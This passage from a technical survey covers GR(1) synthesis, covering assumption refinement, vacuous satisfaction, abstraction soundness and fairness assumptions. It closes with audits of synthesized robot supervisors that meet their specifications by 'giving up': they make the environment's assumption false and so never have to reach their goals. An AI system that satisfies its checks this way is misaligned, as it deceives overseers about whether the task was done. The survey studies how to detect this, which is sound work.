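Other methods use the counterstrategy itself. In 2011, Li, Dworkin and Seshia proposed that the engineer supply templates, such as "infinitely often ?", for a program to fill in. The program looks for a completed template that is true of the counterstrategy and adds its negation as an assumption. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, 2013) replaced the templates with patterns that a program computes from the counterstrategy's graph. The engineer only has to choose which variables the assumptions may mention.

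In the door example, without an assumption about the door, the simplest counterstrategy is to keep it closed forever. Its graph has a single state, labeled "closed", that leads back to itself. In one round of the method, the program looks for three kinds of formula that are true of every run of this graph and negates each to get a candidate assumption. It discards candidates that contradict the existing assumptions, then tests whether the rest make the specification realizable.

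| True of the counterstrategy | Candidate assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FG closed | GF open | Realizable, but the blocking robot also wins |
| F closed | G open | Discarded, because the door starts closed |
| F(closed ∧ X closed) | G(closed → X open) | Realizable, but only because the environment has no legal second move |

The third candidate requires a closed door to open at the next step. But the robot starts at S in front of a closed door, and under the physical rule this door stays closed. The environment must therefore break one of its rules at the second step, and the robot wins immediately. The consistency check doesn't detect this because it tests only whether some trace satisfies all the assumptions. Such traces exist, but in all of them the robot starts somewhere else. The check accepts them because the robot's starting position is part of the guarantee, which it doesn't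 test.

This round produces two assumptions that make the specification realizable, but the robot can make both false. The round can't produce the more accurate assumption "infinitely often the door is open or the robot is at S", because the published patterns contain only the environment's variables. Alur and colleagues say their procedures can easily be extended to the system's variables.

One test of the method used the specification for ARM's bus arbiter, with the assumption that the receiving device is ready infinitely often deleted. The program recovered the deleted assumption from a single counterstrategy with five states. A longer search also found another repair, the assumption that one client never requests the bus after the first step. Both repairs make the specification realizable, and we can tell that the first is right only because we know how the bus works.

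Repairs that forbid an input altogether are a recurring problem. In another example from the same paper, clients send "request" and "clear" signals, and two of the three example repairs amount to assuming that no client ever sends "clear". Alur and colleagues note that such assumptions may not match what the designer intended, and they leave the choice to the user.

### The environment always gets the blame

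The method in *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* (Cavezza and Alrajeh, 2016) also removes the need to choose variables. It starts from an unrealizable core, a subset of the guarantees that is unrealizable by itself, and computes a Craig interpolant. If two statements contradict each other, an interpolant is a third statement that follows from the first, contradicts the second and uses only terms they share. Here the first statement describes the assumptions and a run of the counterstrategy, and the second describes the guarantees in the core. The interpolant therefore explains why the run defeats those guarantees, and its negation supplies candidate assumptions.

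Both papers use the example of a lift that serves three floors and may move only when someone has pressed a button. The specification is realizable until the designer also requires the lift to visit every floor infinitely often. The environment can then win by never pressing a button. The first repair that Cavezza and Alrajeh's program finds is to assume that someone has pressed a button at the start. This contradicts an existing assumption, so the specification becomes only trivially realizable. The program then lengthens the run by repeating its loop once, and finds two more repairs. One assumes that whenever no button is on, someone presses one at the next step, and the other assumes that someone presses a button infinitely often. Alur and colleagues find the same two with their method and consider the second more reasonable.

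Either repair requires people to keep calling the lift so that it can make trips nobody needs. A more natural repair would change the new guarantee so that the lift visits the floors people call it to. But a program that can only add assumptions always treats an unrealizable specification as a fault of the environment.

Realizability is also weak evidence that assumptions describe the real environment, because many different sets of assumptions can make the same specification realizable. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019), in *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications*, compared search methods on six unrealizable specifications, running each for 24 hours. For a self-balancing robot, the ordinary search examined 1,980 sets of added assumptions. It found 896 that made the specification realizable without contradicting the existing assumptions, and another 401 that were contradictory.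 Some of the 896 may be equivalent, because the researchers compared only the text of the formulas. But an engineer would still have to choose among hundreds of candidates, all generated without information about the robot's actual surroundings.

Cavezza and colleagues prefer short repairs. They call an added assumption redundant if the others already exclude every counterstrategy found so far, and their program removes redundant assumptions as it searches. In the example with the "clear" signal, an earlier method first added the assumption that the signal is off infinitely often. This wasn't enough, so it also added the assumption that no "clear" signal follows a step with invalid data. The second assumption is enough on its own, so the new method drops the first. For the balancing robot, the most common number of added assumptions in a solution fell from three to two. Shorter repairs restrict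 the environment less and are easier for an engineer to read and judge, but a short assumption can still be false.

Maoz, Ringert and Shalom (2019), in *Symbolic Repairs for GR(1) Specifications*, sped up the search with two algorithms that handle sets of states at once. One can produce many repairs but sometimes misses a repair that exists, while the other always finds a repair if there is one but returns only one. Several repairs may be more useful to an engineer who knows the environment, because the real environment may not satisfy the single repair that the second algorithm returns.

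### Assumptions as demands on other components

An assumption doesn't have to describe an existing environment if someone is going to build the environment to fit it. Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, have this use in mind. They compute an assumption for one component and intend it to become a requirement on the others. A good assumption in their sense meets three conditions:

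- It is sufficient: the component can win from every state from which the two sides could win by cooperating.
- It is implementable: the environment can fulfill it whatever the component does.
- It is permissive: it allows every trace on which the component's goal is met.

The third condition is needed because the other components have goals too. Suppose one component's goal is for the system to eventually stay within two states, v₁ and v₂. A neighboring component decides when to leave v₁, and its goal is to stay there forever. An assumption that the neighbor keeps making a certain move out of v₁ may be sufficient and implementable, but it prevents the neighbor from achieving its goal. A permissive assumption only requires the neighbor to stop making the move that leads out of both states, so both components can succeed.

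Anand and colleagues build their assumptions from three kinds of condition. A condition can require the environment never to make certain moves, to eventually stop making certain moves, or to make at least one move from a group infinitely often if it has infinitely many opportunities to do so. Computing the assumptions takes time that grows at most with the fourth power of the number of states in the game. They avoid the NP-hard problem that Chatterjee and colleagues faced because they require the assumption to be permissive rather than minimal.

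The door assumptions we derived from the game are also permissive. The robot can't keep visiting both rooms unless the door keeps opening for it, so every successful trace satisfies the assumptions. An assumption that the door opens within five steps would also let the robot do its job, but it would exclude slower doors with which the robot could succeed.

If another team agrees to build the door controller to this assumption, we can check the assumption by verifying their controller. The bus arbiter's assumption is also a requirement on other components, because ARM's standard forbids devices that are never ready. Nobody can make such an agreement for everyone who uses a street. Traffic rules may forbid cyclists to ride towards the delivery vehicle, but the vehicle still has to deal with a cyclist who ignores them.

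### Unnecessary assumptions

Engineers also add assumptions that the controller doesn't need. In *Which of My Assumptions are Unnecessary for Realizability*, Shalom and Maoz (2023) detect these by computing an assumptions core, a subset of the assumptions that is enough for realizability but stops being enough if any one is removed. They found that unnecessary assumptions were very common in benchmarks from the literature.

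Controllers built with unnecessary assumptions have been described as "inflexible and fragile", because they meet their guarantees in fewer environments. Suppose a robot must keep visiting two rooms connected by a door, and an engineer adds to its specification the assumption that a lamp in room A is on infinitely often, although the robot doesn't need the lamp. The GR(1) algorithm allows a controller to wait for as long as any one assumption goal is false, so the robot may stop visiting the rooms whenever the lamp is off. If the bulb burns out, the robot can stay in room A forever and still satisfy its specification, even though the door works. Without the lamp assumption, the robot has to keep visiting both rooms whether the lamp works or not.

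Removing unnecessary assumptions also reduced total synthesis time in almost all of Shalom and Maoz's cases, even counting the time spent finding them. The resulting controllers could reach more states but took less memory to represent.

A core leaves out assumptions that the proof doesn't need, whether or not they are true. Suppose room B had a front door and a back door, and the engineer assumed that each keeps opening. Either assumption might be enough for the proof, and the core would then keep only one. If the front door later jams, the robot must still do its job only if the core kept the assumption about the back door. The program that computes the core has no information about which door is more reliable.

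### Testing assumptions against data

Two recent projects start from records or simulations of behavior. Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces*, learn a whole specification from examples of good and bad runs. Their program fixes the GR(1) format and uses a constraint solver to fill in the parts, starting with single facts and moving on to longer combinations. The result must meet two conditions:

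- On every good trace, if all the assumptions hold, all the guarantees hold.
- On every bad trace, all the assumptions hold and at least one guarantee fails.

For each of 120 benchmarks, the program received 20 good and 20 bad traces, which the researchers had generated from a known specification. It found a specification for 98 of the benchmarks within three minutes each, and all 98 specifications were realizable. The experiment therefore shows how well the program separates good traces from bad ones, but not whether it finds assumptions that hold in a real building or street.

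The two conditions also allow a good trace to pass by violating the assumptions, since only the bad traces have to satisfy them. Suppose all the good runs of our robot took place by day with the lamp off, and all the bad runs took place at night with the lamp on and the robot never visiting its charging station. The program could then return "if the lamp is on infinitely often, the robot visits the charging station infinitely often". This formula separates the two groups, but its assumption is false in every good run, and the robot may never have visited the charging station in those either.

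It also means little that the learned specifications are realizable, because their format makes this likely. The "infinitely often" assumptions can mention only the environment's variables, and the corresponding guarantees can mention only the system's. If a specification contains nothing else, a controller can ignore its inputs and produce the required outputs in turn. The format also excludes the accurate assumption about our door, because that assumption mentions both the door and the robot's position.

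Ryan and Sturton, in *Leveraging Piecewise Composition to Infer Environment Constraints for Hardware Designs*, test each assumption before they accept it. In this 2025 work in progress, they verify one module of a chip, and the rest of the chip is the module's environment. Their program first finds a condition on the inputs under which the module violates its required property. It then simulates the module's real operating environment to look for evidence that this condition can occur. If the condition can occur, the design has a bug. If the program finds no such evidence, it adds the assumption that the condition never occurs and repeats the search.

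The researchers tested this procedure on the instruction decoder of an open-source processor. The program produced 12 assumptions that were enough to prove the property, each in about 4 to 6 seconds, and the simulation supported them. When the researchers inserted two bugs, the procedure exposed both. A program that accepted any assumption sufficient for the proof could have hidden these bugs by assuming the inputs that trigger them never occur. The evidence covers only one module and one main property, but the procedure compares each assumption with the environment in which the module will work.

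Checking an assumption against the real environment is easier for a decoder on a chip than for a vehicle on a street, because engineers have the complete design of the decoder's surroundings and can simulate it. For the vehicle, they have to collect observations, and whether these can refute an assumption depends on the kind of assumption. One cyclist riding towards the vehicle at 3 m/s refutes the assumption that obstacles approach at no more than 1 m/s. But no finite record can refute the assumption that a door opens infinitely often, so an engineer who wants to test it has to replace it with a stronger one, such as "the door opens at least once an hour".

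A record without violations is also limited evidence that an assumption holds. If one obstacle in a thousand approached too fast, 3,000 independent encounters would include no such obstacle about 5% of the time. At that rate, a vehicle that meets a thousand obstacles a day would face one that approached too fast about once a day. The recorded encounters also have to come from the streets and times of day in which the vehicle will work.

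Observation can continue after deployment. Giannakopoulou and colleagues, who worked on software for an experimental Mars rover, suggested using generated assumptions as runtime monitors that warn or trigger special behavior when the environment violates the assumptions. This works only if the warning comes early enough. In the braking example, a monitor that first detects the approaching obstacle at 12 m warns 1.2 seconds before the collision, when the vehicle can only brake, as it would have done anyway. To prevent the collision, the vehicle would have to slow to about 8.3 m/s before the obstacle comes into view, for example after meeting other moving obstacles on the same street.

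## Which results carry over from an abstract model to the real system

Suppose an engineer has checked that her assumptions are true of the street where her vehicle works. Her proof is still about a simplified model of the vehicle and the street, called an abstraction. She can hardly avoid simplifying, because every additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states. In *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues describe a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 one-bit memory cells that two existing model checkers could not handle. After their program simplified 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables, the check ran and found a subtle error.

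A simplified model is normally an over-approximation: it allows every behavior of the real system and usually more. In *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) require that every real state belong to some state of the model and that every real step correspond to a step between the model's states. Every trace of the real system is therefore also a trace of the model.

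### Proofs carry over, but witnesses may not

Suppose every trace of the real system is also a trace of the model. If every trace of the model satisfies "assumption → guarantee", then so does every trace of the real system, so an engineer can establish the requirement for the real system by proving it on the model.

A non-vacuous pass means that some trace in M contains the triggering event, but that trace may be one the simplification added.

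For example, suppose a client sends requests to an arbiter through a cable that nobody has plugged in. The real system has four states: unplugged, plugged in and quiet, request, and grant. It starts and stays unplugged. An engineer who leaves the cable out of the model merges the first two states, so the model has only three.

| State of the model | Next state in the model | Next state in reality |
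|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet or request | If unplugged: unplugged. If plugged in: quiet or request |
| Request | Grant | Grant |
| Grant | Quiet | Plugged in and quiet |

The requirement G(request → X grant) holds in the model, so it also holds in the real system. The vacuity check for "grant" tests whether the model satisfies G ¬request. The model doesn't, and the model checker returns the witness quiet, request, grant, quiet, and so on. The engineer concludes that the arbiter can answer requests, but the real system never receives one.

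Gurfinkel and Chechik give a counterexample of the same form, but they also prove that a requirement that is vacuous in an over-approximation is vacuous in the real system too. Under their definition, a requirement is vacuous if it holds on all traces however a new proposition x behaves, and whatever holds on all traces of the over-approximation also holds on all traces of the real system. An engineer can therefore trust a report of vacuity on the model, but a requirement that is not vacuous in the model may still be vacuous in the real system.

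The theorem depends on that test. If we allowed only formulas about the model's facts as replacements, leaving the blinking light beside the lamp out of the model could lead us to find a vacuity that the real system doesn't have. This is a practical reason to prefer the freely varying proposition when a fact occurs with both polarities.

Some simplifications preserve all the behavior relevant to the requirement, so both kinds of result carry over to the real system. For example, an engineer can delete variables that cannot influence the requirement, or merge states that differ only by a symmetry. The cable cannot be left out in this way, because it determines whether requests arrive.

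### Checking whether a witness is real

A witness proves something about the real system only if the real system can produce it. To ensure this, the engineer can prove the requirement on an over-approximation and look for witnesses in an under-approximation, which allows only real behavior but perhaps not all of it. *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement* presents a search that produces under-approximations. The engineer can also look for witnesses in recorded runs of the real system.

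We can also test a witness from the over-approximation against the real system. Clarke and colleagues developed such a test for counterexamples, and it works for witnesses too, since a witness is a counterexample to the strengthened formula. We start with the real initial states that belong to the witness's first state. We then compute which real states can follow them, keep those that belong to the witness's second state, and continue along the witness. If no states are left at any step, no real trace follows the witness.

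In the example, the only real initial state is "unplugged", and its only successor is itself. "Unplugged" does not belong to the abstract state "request", so the witness fails at its second step. The usual remedy is to split the abstract state that allowed the false step. Splitting "quiet" into "unplugged" and "plugged in" gives a model in which no request ever occurs, and the vacuity check then reports the vacuity.

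However, the standard procedure checks the requirement on the model and examines traces only if the requirement fails. Someone who wants to know whether a pass is vacuous has to run the test on witnesses separately.

For machines with continuous positions and speeds, a program often cannot compute the set of next states exactly and uses a larger set instead. If the larger set becomes empty, the witness is spurious. If it doesn't, the witness may still be spurious, and the engineer has to find a real run that follows it, for example by simulation.

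Three-valued abstraction avoids some of these difficulties by recording which steps are certain and which are only possible, so a check can return "true", "false" or "unknown". In *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking*, Grumberg (2022) contrasts it with ordinary abstraction, which can verify only statements about all traces, and judges the additional power worth the extra effort.

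### Simplifying the conditions

A model state usually stands for many real states, and a fact such as "the obstacle is close" may be true in some of them and false in others. Clarke and colleagues avoid this by merging only states that agree on every fact in the requirement. When the model is a grid over continuous quantities, the boundary between where a fact is true and where it is false often cuts through cells, and the engineer must decide how to label them.

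Suppose the requirement is that whenever an obstacle is closer than 5 m, the vehicle drives slower than 3 m/s at the next step. The model divides distances and speeds into cells of width 2.

| Cell | Condition | True in the cell | Label for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 m | Closer than 5 m | Everywhere | True |
| 4–6 m | Closer than 5 m | In part | True |
| 6–8 m | Closer than 5 m | Nowhere | False |
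| 0–2 m/s | Slower than 3 m/s | Everywhere | True |
| 2–4 m/s | Slower than 3 m/s | In part | False |

The simplified "if" part must cover every real triggering situation, and the simplified "then" part must cover only real successes. If we labeled the cell from 4 to 6 m as "not close", the proof would accept a vehicle that travels at 8 m/s at a distance of 4.5 m. If we labeled the cell from 2 to 4 m/s as "slow", it would accept one that travels at 3.5 m/s.

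Peper and colleagues state this as a rule for any LTL formula. We first rewrite the formula so that negations apply only to basic facts, and leave the temporal operators as they are. A fact without a negation then counts as true in a cell only if it is true in every real state of the cell. A negated fact counts as satisfied only if the fact is false in every one of those states. This is the same polarity rule as in the vacuity check. The trigger in G(close → X slow) occurs negatively, so it must count as true in a cell if it is true in at least one real state of the cell. The whole assumption in "assumption → guarantee" also occurs negatively, so it must count as satisfied whenever it might be.

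This labeling rule makes the requirement stricter, so a vehicle that does 8 m/s at 5.5 m fails on the model although it meets the actual requirement. The rule also creates false triggers. A vehicle that always keeps at least 5.5 m away may pass through the cell from 4 to 6 m, and the vacuity check would count this as an encounter with a close obstacle. A search for witnesses therefore needs the opposite rule, which labels an obstacle close only if it is close everywhere in the cell.

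### Too much environment and too little

If an abstract model allows the environment extra behavior, a proof on the model still holds for the real system, but such a proof may be impossible to find. Peper and colleagues measured this loss as the share of starting cells that the model checker could confirm, out of those from which the real system meets its requirement. They tested a simple system that spirals towards a point, a car that must climb out of a valley, and a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. When they over-approximated each step with a rectangular box, the model checker confirmed 93% of these cells for the spiraling system, 84% for the car and 22% for the wheeled vehicle.

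In synthesis, the same loss can make a task unrealizable. This happens, for example, if a model of a reliable door also allows the door to stay shut forever. The engineer then has to refine the model or add an assumption.

Leaving out real behavior is worse, because the proof succeeds but does not cover every real run. Peper and colleagues list four errors that inexperienced modelers tend to make: covering too little of the state space, omitting steps, deleting inconvenient behavior without justification, and mislabeling conditions. With any of these errors, the real system may violate a requirement that holds on the model.

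One of Peper and colleagues' own methods carries this risk. It draws random states, simulates one step from each, and puts only the observed steps into the model. It stops when a statistical bound shows, with a chosen confidence, that the total probability of unseen steps is below a threshold β. They infer that the model then contains every step whose own probability is at least β. The inference is valid, but it covers no steps in their examples, because none has a probability that high. The threshold in their worked example is 10%, but with a grid of 1,000 equal cells and uniform sampling, no step out of a cell can have a probability above 0.1%. Their experiments use a threshold of 1% and at least 10,000 cells.

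For 10,000 cells, the bound on the total still means that the missing steps together have less probability than 100 whole cells. The method drew about 1.4 million samples for these grids, an average of more than 140 per cell, so the real gaps are probably much smaller. But a rare triggering event may lie in one of these gaps.

Synthesis adds a condition because the agent chooses its own moves. The model may give the environment more options than it really has, but it must not give the agent extra options, or the controller may rely on a move that the real agent can't make.

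Extra environment options in a model can also cause harm that a correctness proof does not reveal. Suppose the engineer models our robot and door but forgets the rule that a closed door cannot open while the robot stands at S. The model then allows more behavior than the real system, so proofs still carry over. Suppose also that the robot waits at S until the door opens, crosses to B, returns to A as soon as it can, and goes back to S to wait again. In the model, this robot does its job whenever the door keeps opening. It passes the vacuity check, and it is non-conflicting because the door can open at any step.

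The real robot starts at S in front of a closed door and waits there forever. It satisfies the specification, as proved, but only because its own position keeps the assumption false. The robot was non-conflicting in the model because the model included a door opening that does not occur in the real system.

### Idle loops and fairness

Simplifying a system causes particular trouble for liveness requirements. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that changes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If we merge green and yellow into one state, "go", the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself. The model then has the trace red, go, go, go, and so on forever, which violates the requirement that the light is red infinitely often, even though the real light satisfies it.

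Peper and colleagues explain that the model does not record how long the system has been in a cell. A vehicle may need three steps to cross a cell, so the model must allow it to stay for another step, and therefore also allows it to stay forever. In one model of the wheeled vehicle, only about 0.1% of cells had a loop of this kind. Removing these loops raised the share of good starting cells that the model checker could confirm from 24% to 63%, because a single loop can prevent the checker from confirming any starting cell from which the vehicle might reach it.

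We can remove an idle loop in three ways, which affect soundness differently. One is to refine the model, for example by separating green from yellow again. This is safe, but it can be slow and does not always help. For a coarse model of the car in the valley, refinement took over an hour and raised the confirmed share from 8% to 43%. For the wheeled vehicle, it did not help.

Another way to justify deleting a loop from the abstract model is to prove that the real system always leaves the cell. Peper and colleagues compute which states can still be in the cell after one step, two steps and so on, and delete the loop if none are left after some fixed number. In the system that spirals towards a point, the loop on the cell around that point stays, because the real system does remain there. They also offer a version based on sampling. If 469 random runs all leave the cell within 50 steps, then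 with 99% confidence at least 99% of all runs do, but a few runs may still never leave.

Even with a proof, deleting the loop removes finite stays as well as endless ones. If the vehicle needs three steps to cross a cell, a model without the loop has it leave after one. This makes no difference to "the vehicle eventually reaches the goal", but "the vehicle is in the next cell one step later" would hold in the model and fail in reality. The requirements in Peper and colleagues' case studies don't use "next", so this problem doesn't affect them.

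The third way is to keep the loop and add a fairness assumption. *Solving Two-Player Games under Progress Assumptions* (2023) describes a common form, in which the modeler marks certain steps as live. If the system is infinitely often in the state where a live step begins, it must take that step infinitely often. For the step from "go" to "red", this is

GF go → GF(go ∧ X red).

The fairness assumption excludes the endless "go", and the proof succeeds. But a second traffic light, whose controller can jam on green, has exactly the same model once green and yellow are merged. The endless trace red, go, go, go, ... is spurious for the working light and real for the defective one. The fairness assumption removes it in both cases, and the model can't be used to check whether that assumption is true.

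*Solving Two-Player Games under Progress Assumptions* also mentions fairness for processes that share a resource, like the clients of Pnueli's arbiter, where each process's own implementation must ensure that the process eventually gives the resource back. Programmers who write these processes can check that this happens, but there may be no one to enforce a fairness assumption about physical objects.

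Conner and colleagues show how hard it is to word the assumption that if a robot keeps attempting an action, such as grasping a cup, it eventually succeeds. A simple version, GF(attempt → X completed), is true whenever the robot is infinitely often not attempting the action. So if the robot stops to log each failure before it tries again, every grasp can fail and the assumption still holds.

They therefore add a variable, "pending", that records an unfinished attempt, and assume GF(¬pending ∨ X completed). Under this assumption, a robot that keeps trying eventually succeeds. But if the robot fails once and never tries again, the attempt stays pending forever and the environment can no longer meet the assumption. The controller then no longer has to meet its liveness goals, so it can satisfy the specification by giving up. The assumption is also false if someone has glued the cup to the table,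 even though both the robot and the environment behave well.

### Requirements that the environment model enforces by itself

A modeler can also simplify the environment so much that the requirement holds whatever the agent does. *Finding Environment Guarantees* (Chechik, Gheorghiu and Gurfinkel) gives the example of a traffic-light controller that must eventually turn the light green whenever a car trips a sensor. If a mistake in the environment model keeps the sensor off forever, every controller satisfies this requirement.

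An ordinary vacuity check would also flag this pass, but it would give the same report if the controller caused the problem by never sending a signal that the sensor needs. To separate the two cases, Chechik and colleagues divide the model's variables and rules between the environment and the component under test. The environment guarantees a requirement if the requirement holds whatever rules we give the component. They argue that this always indicates a problem, because an engineer who verifies a component expects the result to depend on that component.

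There are exponentially many possible components, so checking them one at a time is not feasible. Chechik and colleagues build one model that represents them all, using a logic with four values: true, false, maybe and definite. A variable that the component controls can be "maybe". A step is "definite" if the environment's rules force it whatever the component does, and "maybe" if it depends on the component.

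In a small example, the environment's only rule is that the sensor is on at the next step if it is off now or the light is green. At the start, the sensor is on and the light is green. The statement "the sensor is never off for two steps in a row" evaluates to true because it follows from the rule alone. The statement "whenever the sensor is off, it stays off for one more step" evaluates to maybe. If the controller keeps the light green, the sensor is never off and the statement holds vacuously. If the controller turns the light red for good, the sensor alternates between on and off and the statement fails.

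An answer of true or false is right for every component. An answer of maybe is less informative, because the method can miss some environment guarantees. In return, the method is no harder than ordinary model checking.

For requirements that every trace must satisfy, which include every LTL formula, a simpler method finds all cases where the requirement holds regardless of the component. We delete the component's rules, so that its variables can take any value at every step, and check the requirement on the resulting model. This model over-approximates the environment combined with any component, so if the requirement holds in the model, it holds for every component.

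Chechik and colleagues applied this method to a published model of TCAS II, the system that warns pilots of a possible collision and advises them to climb or descend. They treated the pilot's own aircraft as the component and one other aircraft as the environment. All four requirements held in the full model. The table shows the results after the researchers removed the rules of the pilot's own aircraft.

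| Requirement | Environment alone | Time, full model | Time, environment alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice of advice is never ambiguous | Holds | 20.6 s | 3.8 s |
| The advice never switches directly from a faster climb to a faster descent | Holds | 20.8 s | 3.8 s |
| If the other aircraft changes direction unnoticed, the advice stays the same | Holds | 27.8 s | 3.9 s |
| The rules for the strength of the maneuver never conflict | Depends on the component | 40.7 s | 6.1 s |

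Three of the four requirements held regardless of how the pilot's own aircraft behaved. The researchers found that the first two held because the modeler had removed much of the logic that computes the advice, leaving the other aircraft's behavior to determine the advice. The third held because its condition never occurred. In the language from which the model was translated, the component evaluates every change in the environment's variables, so the other aircraft could not turn without the component evaluating the turn.

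The fourth result also explained why, as earlier researchers had reported, the model sometimes advised a climb but gave the maneuver a negative strength. Only the strength depended on the pilot's own aircraft, so it could disagree with the direction. A vacuity check had also flagged this requirement, although here the component did matter, and Chechik and colleagues consider that report misleading.

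These results concern a research model, not the equipment in aircraft. The researchers chose four requirements from that one model, so the results don't show how common vacuous satisfaction is in general. They do show that a widely studied model of a safety-critical system could pass essential checks that didn't test the system. Checking the environment alone took less than a fifth of the time of the full verification, so Chechik and colleagues suggest doing it first.

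The check covers only this kind of fault. It would not flag our door specification, because a robot that stays in room A while the door keeps opening violates that specification. It would also miss a controller that never sends the signal its sensor needs.

### Overconstrained models

The risk of vacuous satisfaction is greater in declarative models, which describe a system by a list of constraints instead of rules for computing the next state. Each added constraint removes behaviors, and if the constraints conflict, none are left. *Overconstraint*, a tutorial page for the modeling language Alloy, points out that a check of such a model finds no counterexamples because there are no examples. An overconstrained model accidentally under-approximates the real system, leaving out some of its behaviors, so proofs about the model do not carry over to the system.

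Shlyakhter, Seater and colleagues, in *Debugging Overconstrained Declarative Models Using Unsatisfiable Cores*, find such errors by identifying which parts of a model a proof used. To check a property, their tool combines the model with the negation of the property and uses a solver to search for a solution, which would be a counterexample. If there is none, the solver can return a core, a subset of the constraints that cannot all hold together. The tool highlights everything outside the core as irrelevant, because the user could change any of it and the check would still pass.

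One example is a model of a web cache that should never deliver an outdated page. The check of this property passed, but the tool marked the whole rule for updating the cache as irrelevant. The model included the assumption that every server delivers fresh pages, and the cache was also defined as a server, so the assumption already implied the result. One of the researchers had accidentally introduced this error while simplifying a larger model. After they restricted the assumption to the servers that own the pages, almost the whole model became relevant.

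Chechik and colleagues consider this work the closest in spirit to theirs. Both methods search for parts of a model that made no difference, but core extraction can identify individual constraints and doesn't need a boundary between component and environment.

The tool had mixed results on harder cases. One model of the Firewire protocol allowed for six types of operation but declared seven, so no behavior satisfied the model, and the tool located the error at once. In a model of a scheme for encrypted group messages, a mistaken constraint excluded only some legal behavior. The core contained most of the model, which looked reassuring, and the researchers found the error only when they restricted the check to runs with at least three key servers. In another Firewire model, the tool helped them cut the model down but did not find the mistake.

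Torlak, Chang and Jackson, in *Finding Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of Declarative Specifications*, later developed a method that returns irreducible cores, in which every constraint is needed for the contradiction. This gives the user less to read, but it doesn't solve the problem of partial overconstraint. Shlyakhter and colleagues consider the worst constraints to be those that exclude exactly the behavior that would violate the property. Such a constraint belongs in the core because the proof depends on it, and the rest of the model can look fine. Checking that the model allows good behavior doesn't help much either, since the model may allow plenty of it and exclude only the failures the engineer was looking for.

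## Audits of synthesized robots, learned policies and AI agents

Most of the faults described so far come from hardware models or from puzzles built to demonstrate them. In 2026 researchers also looked for vacuous satisfaction in robot supervisors, in policies learned by trial and error, and in the checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished its task.

### Robots that stop trying

Conner and colleagues synthesize supervisors, the components of a robot's software that select its next action. A supervisor starts a skill, such as moving or grasping, waits for it to report success or failure, and then chooses another. No supervisor could deliver anything if every move failed, so the specification has to account for an environment that reports failure forever.

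They compared two ways of doing this. The first is to assume that a skill the robot keeps attempting eventually succeeds. Without a memory variable for unfinished attempts, this assumption can hold although every attempt fails. With one, the supervisor can defeat it by never trying again. The second way is to assume nothing about success and weaken the guarantee instead:

GF(the goal is reached ∨ a skill fails).

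The supervisor then has to reach its goal only if the failures eventually stop.

The researchers tried both on a coffee machine, a puzzle in which a farmer ferries animals across two rivers, a simulated delivery robot and a quadcopter. They ran the coffee machine with and without possible failures, and the delivery robot with and without a fridge and pantry to open, for six comparisons. The table leaves out the coffee machine that never fails, where the choice makes no difference. "Works" means that the controller passed an audit and the program could turn it into executable software. "Gives up" means that the specification was realizable but the controller could enter a cycle from which it could never reach its goal.

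| Task | Success assumed, no memory | Success assumed, with memory | Guarantee weakened, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine with failures | Works | Works | Works |
| Two rivers | Unrealizable | Works | Works |
| Delivery robot, nothing to open | Unrealizable | Gives up | Works |
| Delivery robot, fridge and pantry | Unrealizable | Gives up | Works |
| Quadcopter | Works | Gives up | Works |

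One of the delivery controllers enters a cycle of three states in which the robot repeatedly tries to put down an item, whether or not the attempt succeeds, and never tries to move. The memory variable still records an earlier move as unfinished, and a move can succeed only if the robot attempts it. The environment therefore can no longer meet the assumption that moves eventually succeed, so the robot no longer has to deliver anything.

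For the delivery robot with nothing to open, this happened in all 44 trials. The trials all used the same task and assumption, so they are not independent cases. They differed only in how the specification represented the skills and in the order of its variables, which can affect which of several winning controllers the tool returns. The result still shows that the tool didn't produce such controllers by a rare accident.

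The usual measurements, memory use and running time, did not reveal the problem. In these trials, synthesis used about as much memory as with the weakened guarantee and took 1.4 to 2 times as long. For one version of the quadcopter specification, the tool ran for more than nine hours before returning a controller that gives up.

Requiring the supervisor to keep retrying did not fix the problem. Conner and colleagues added the guarantee that, infinitely often, each skill either has no unfinished attempt or is active, but the delivery robot's controller behaved exactly as before and still had its trap. The new requirement is a liveness guarantee, which a supervisor does not have to satisfy if it has made its assumption false. It would still have to follow a step-by-step rule about retrying. Conner and colleagues mention such rules as an alternative, together with an explicit way to abandon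 a task.

### What the checks found before and after synthesis

Conner and colleagues also ran the well-separation check on the specifications. If the task included skills that can fail, every specification that assumed success and used the memory variable failed the check. This is correct, since the supervisor can defeat the assumption. Yet the controllers for the coffee machine and the rivers passed the audit, possibly because a supervisor in those tasks can do little except try again, whereas the delivery robot can keep putting things down instead. Every controller that gave up came from a specification that had failed the check, but not every specification that failed produced such a controller.

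The well-separation check also produced a false alarm for the delivery robot. All the robot's specifications failed, including those with working controllers, except a trivial one that tracked only the robot's movements. They failed because of an assumption that the robot never carries two items at once. The supervisor's own rules forbid it to pick up a second item, but the check deletes those rules. Without them, the robot can pick up two items and force a violation of the assumption, which the real supervisor could never do.

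Conner and colleagues reworded the assumption to restrict the next state instead of the present one, and repeated seven of the runs. The false alarm disappeared in all seven, and the tool returned the same controllers as before. Five specifications passed the check, but the other two, which assumed success and used the memory variable, still failed and still produced controllers with traps. Some of the many non-well-separated cases that Maoz and Ringert found among 79 specifications may therefore have reflected wording rather than a real opportunity for the agent to force the environment to violate its assumptions.

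The check can also be slow. For one handwritten delivery specification, it had not finished after 12 hours, although deciding realizability took just over an hour.

Because a check on the specification can't predict what a particular controller will do, Conner and colleagues wrote an auditor that examines the finished controller as a graph of states. It looks for these faults:

- The controller breaks the protocol between supervisor and skills, for example by starting two skills at once.
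- It can reach a state that has no next state.
- It can enter a trap, a cycle from which no path leads to a cycle containing the goal.

The work grows in proportion to the size of the graph, and the largest controller had 677 states. If the auditor confirms a fault, the program stops and produces no executable controller.

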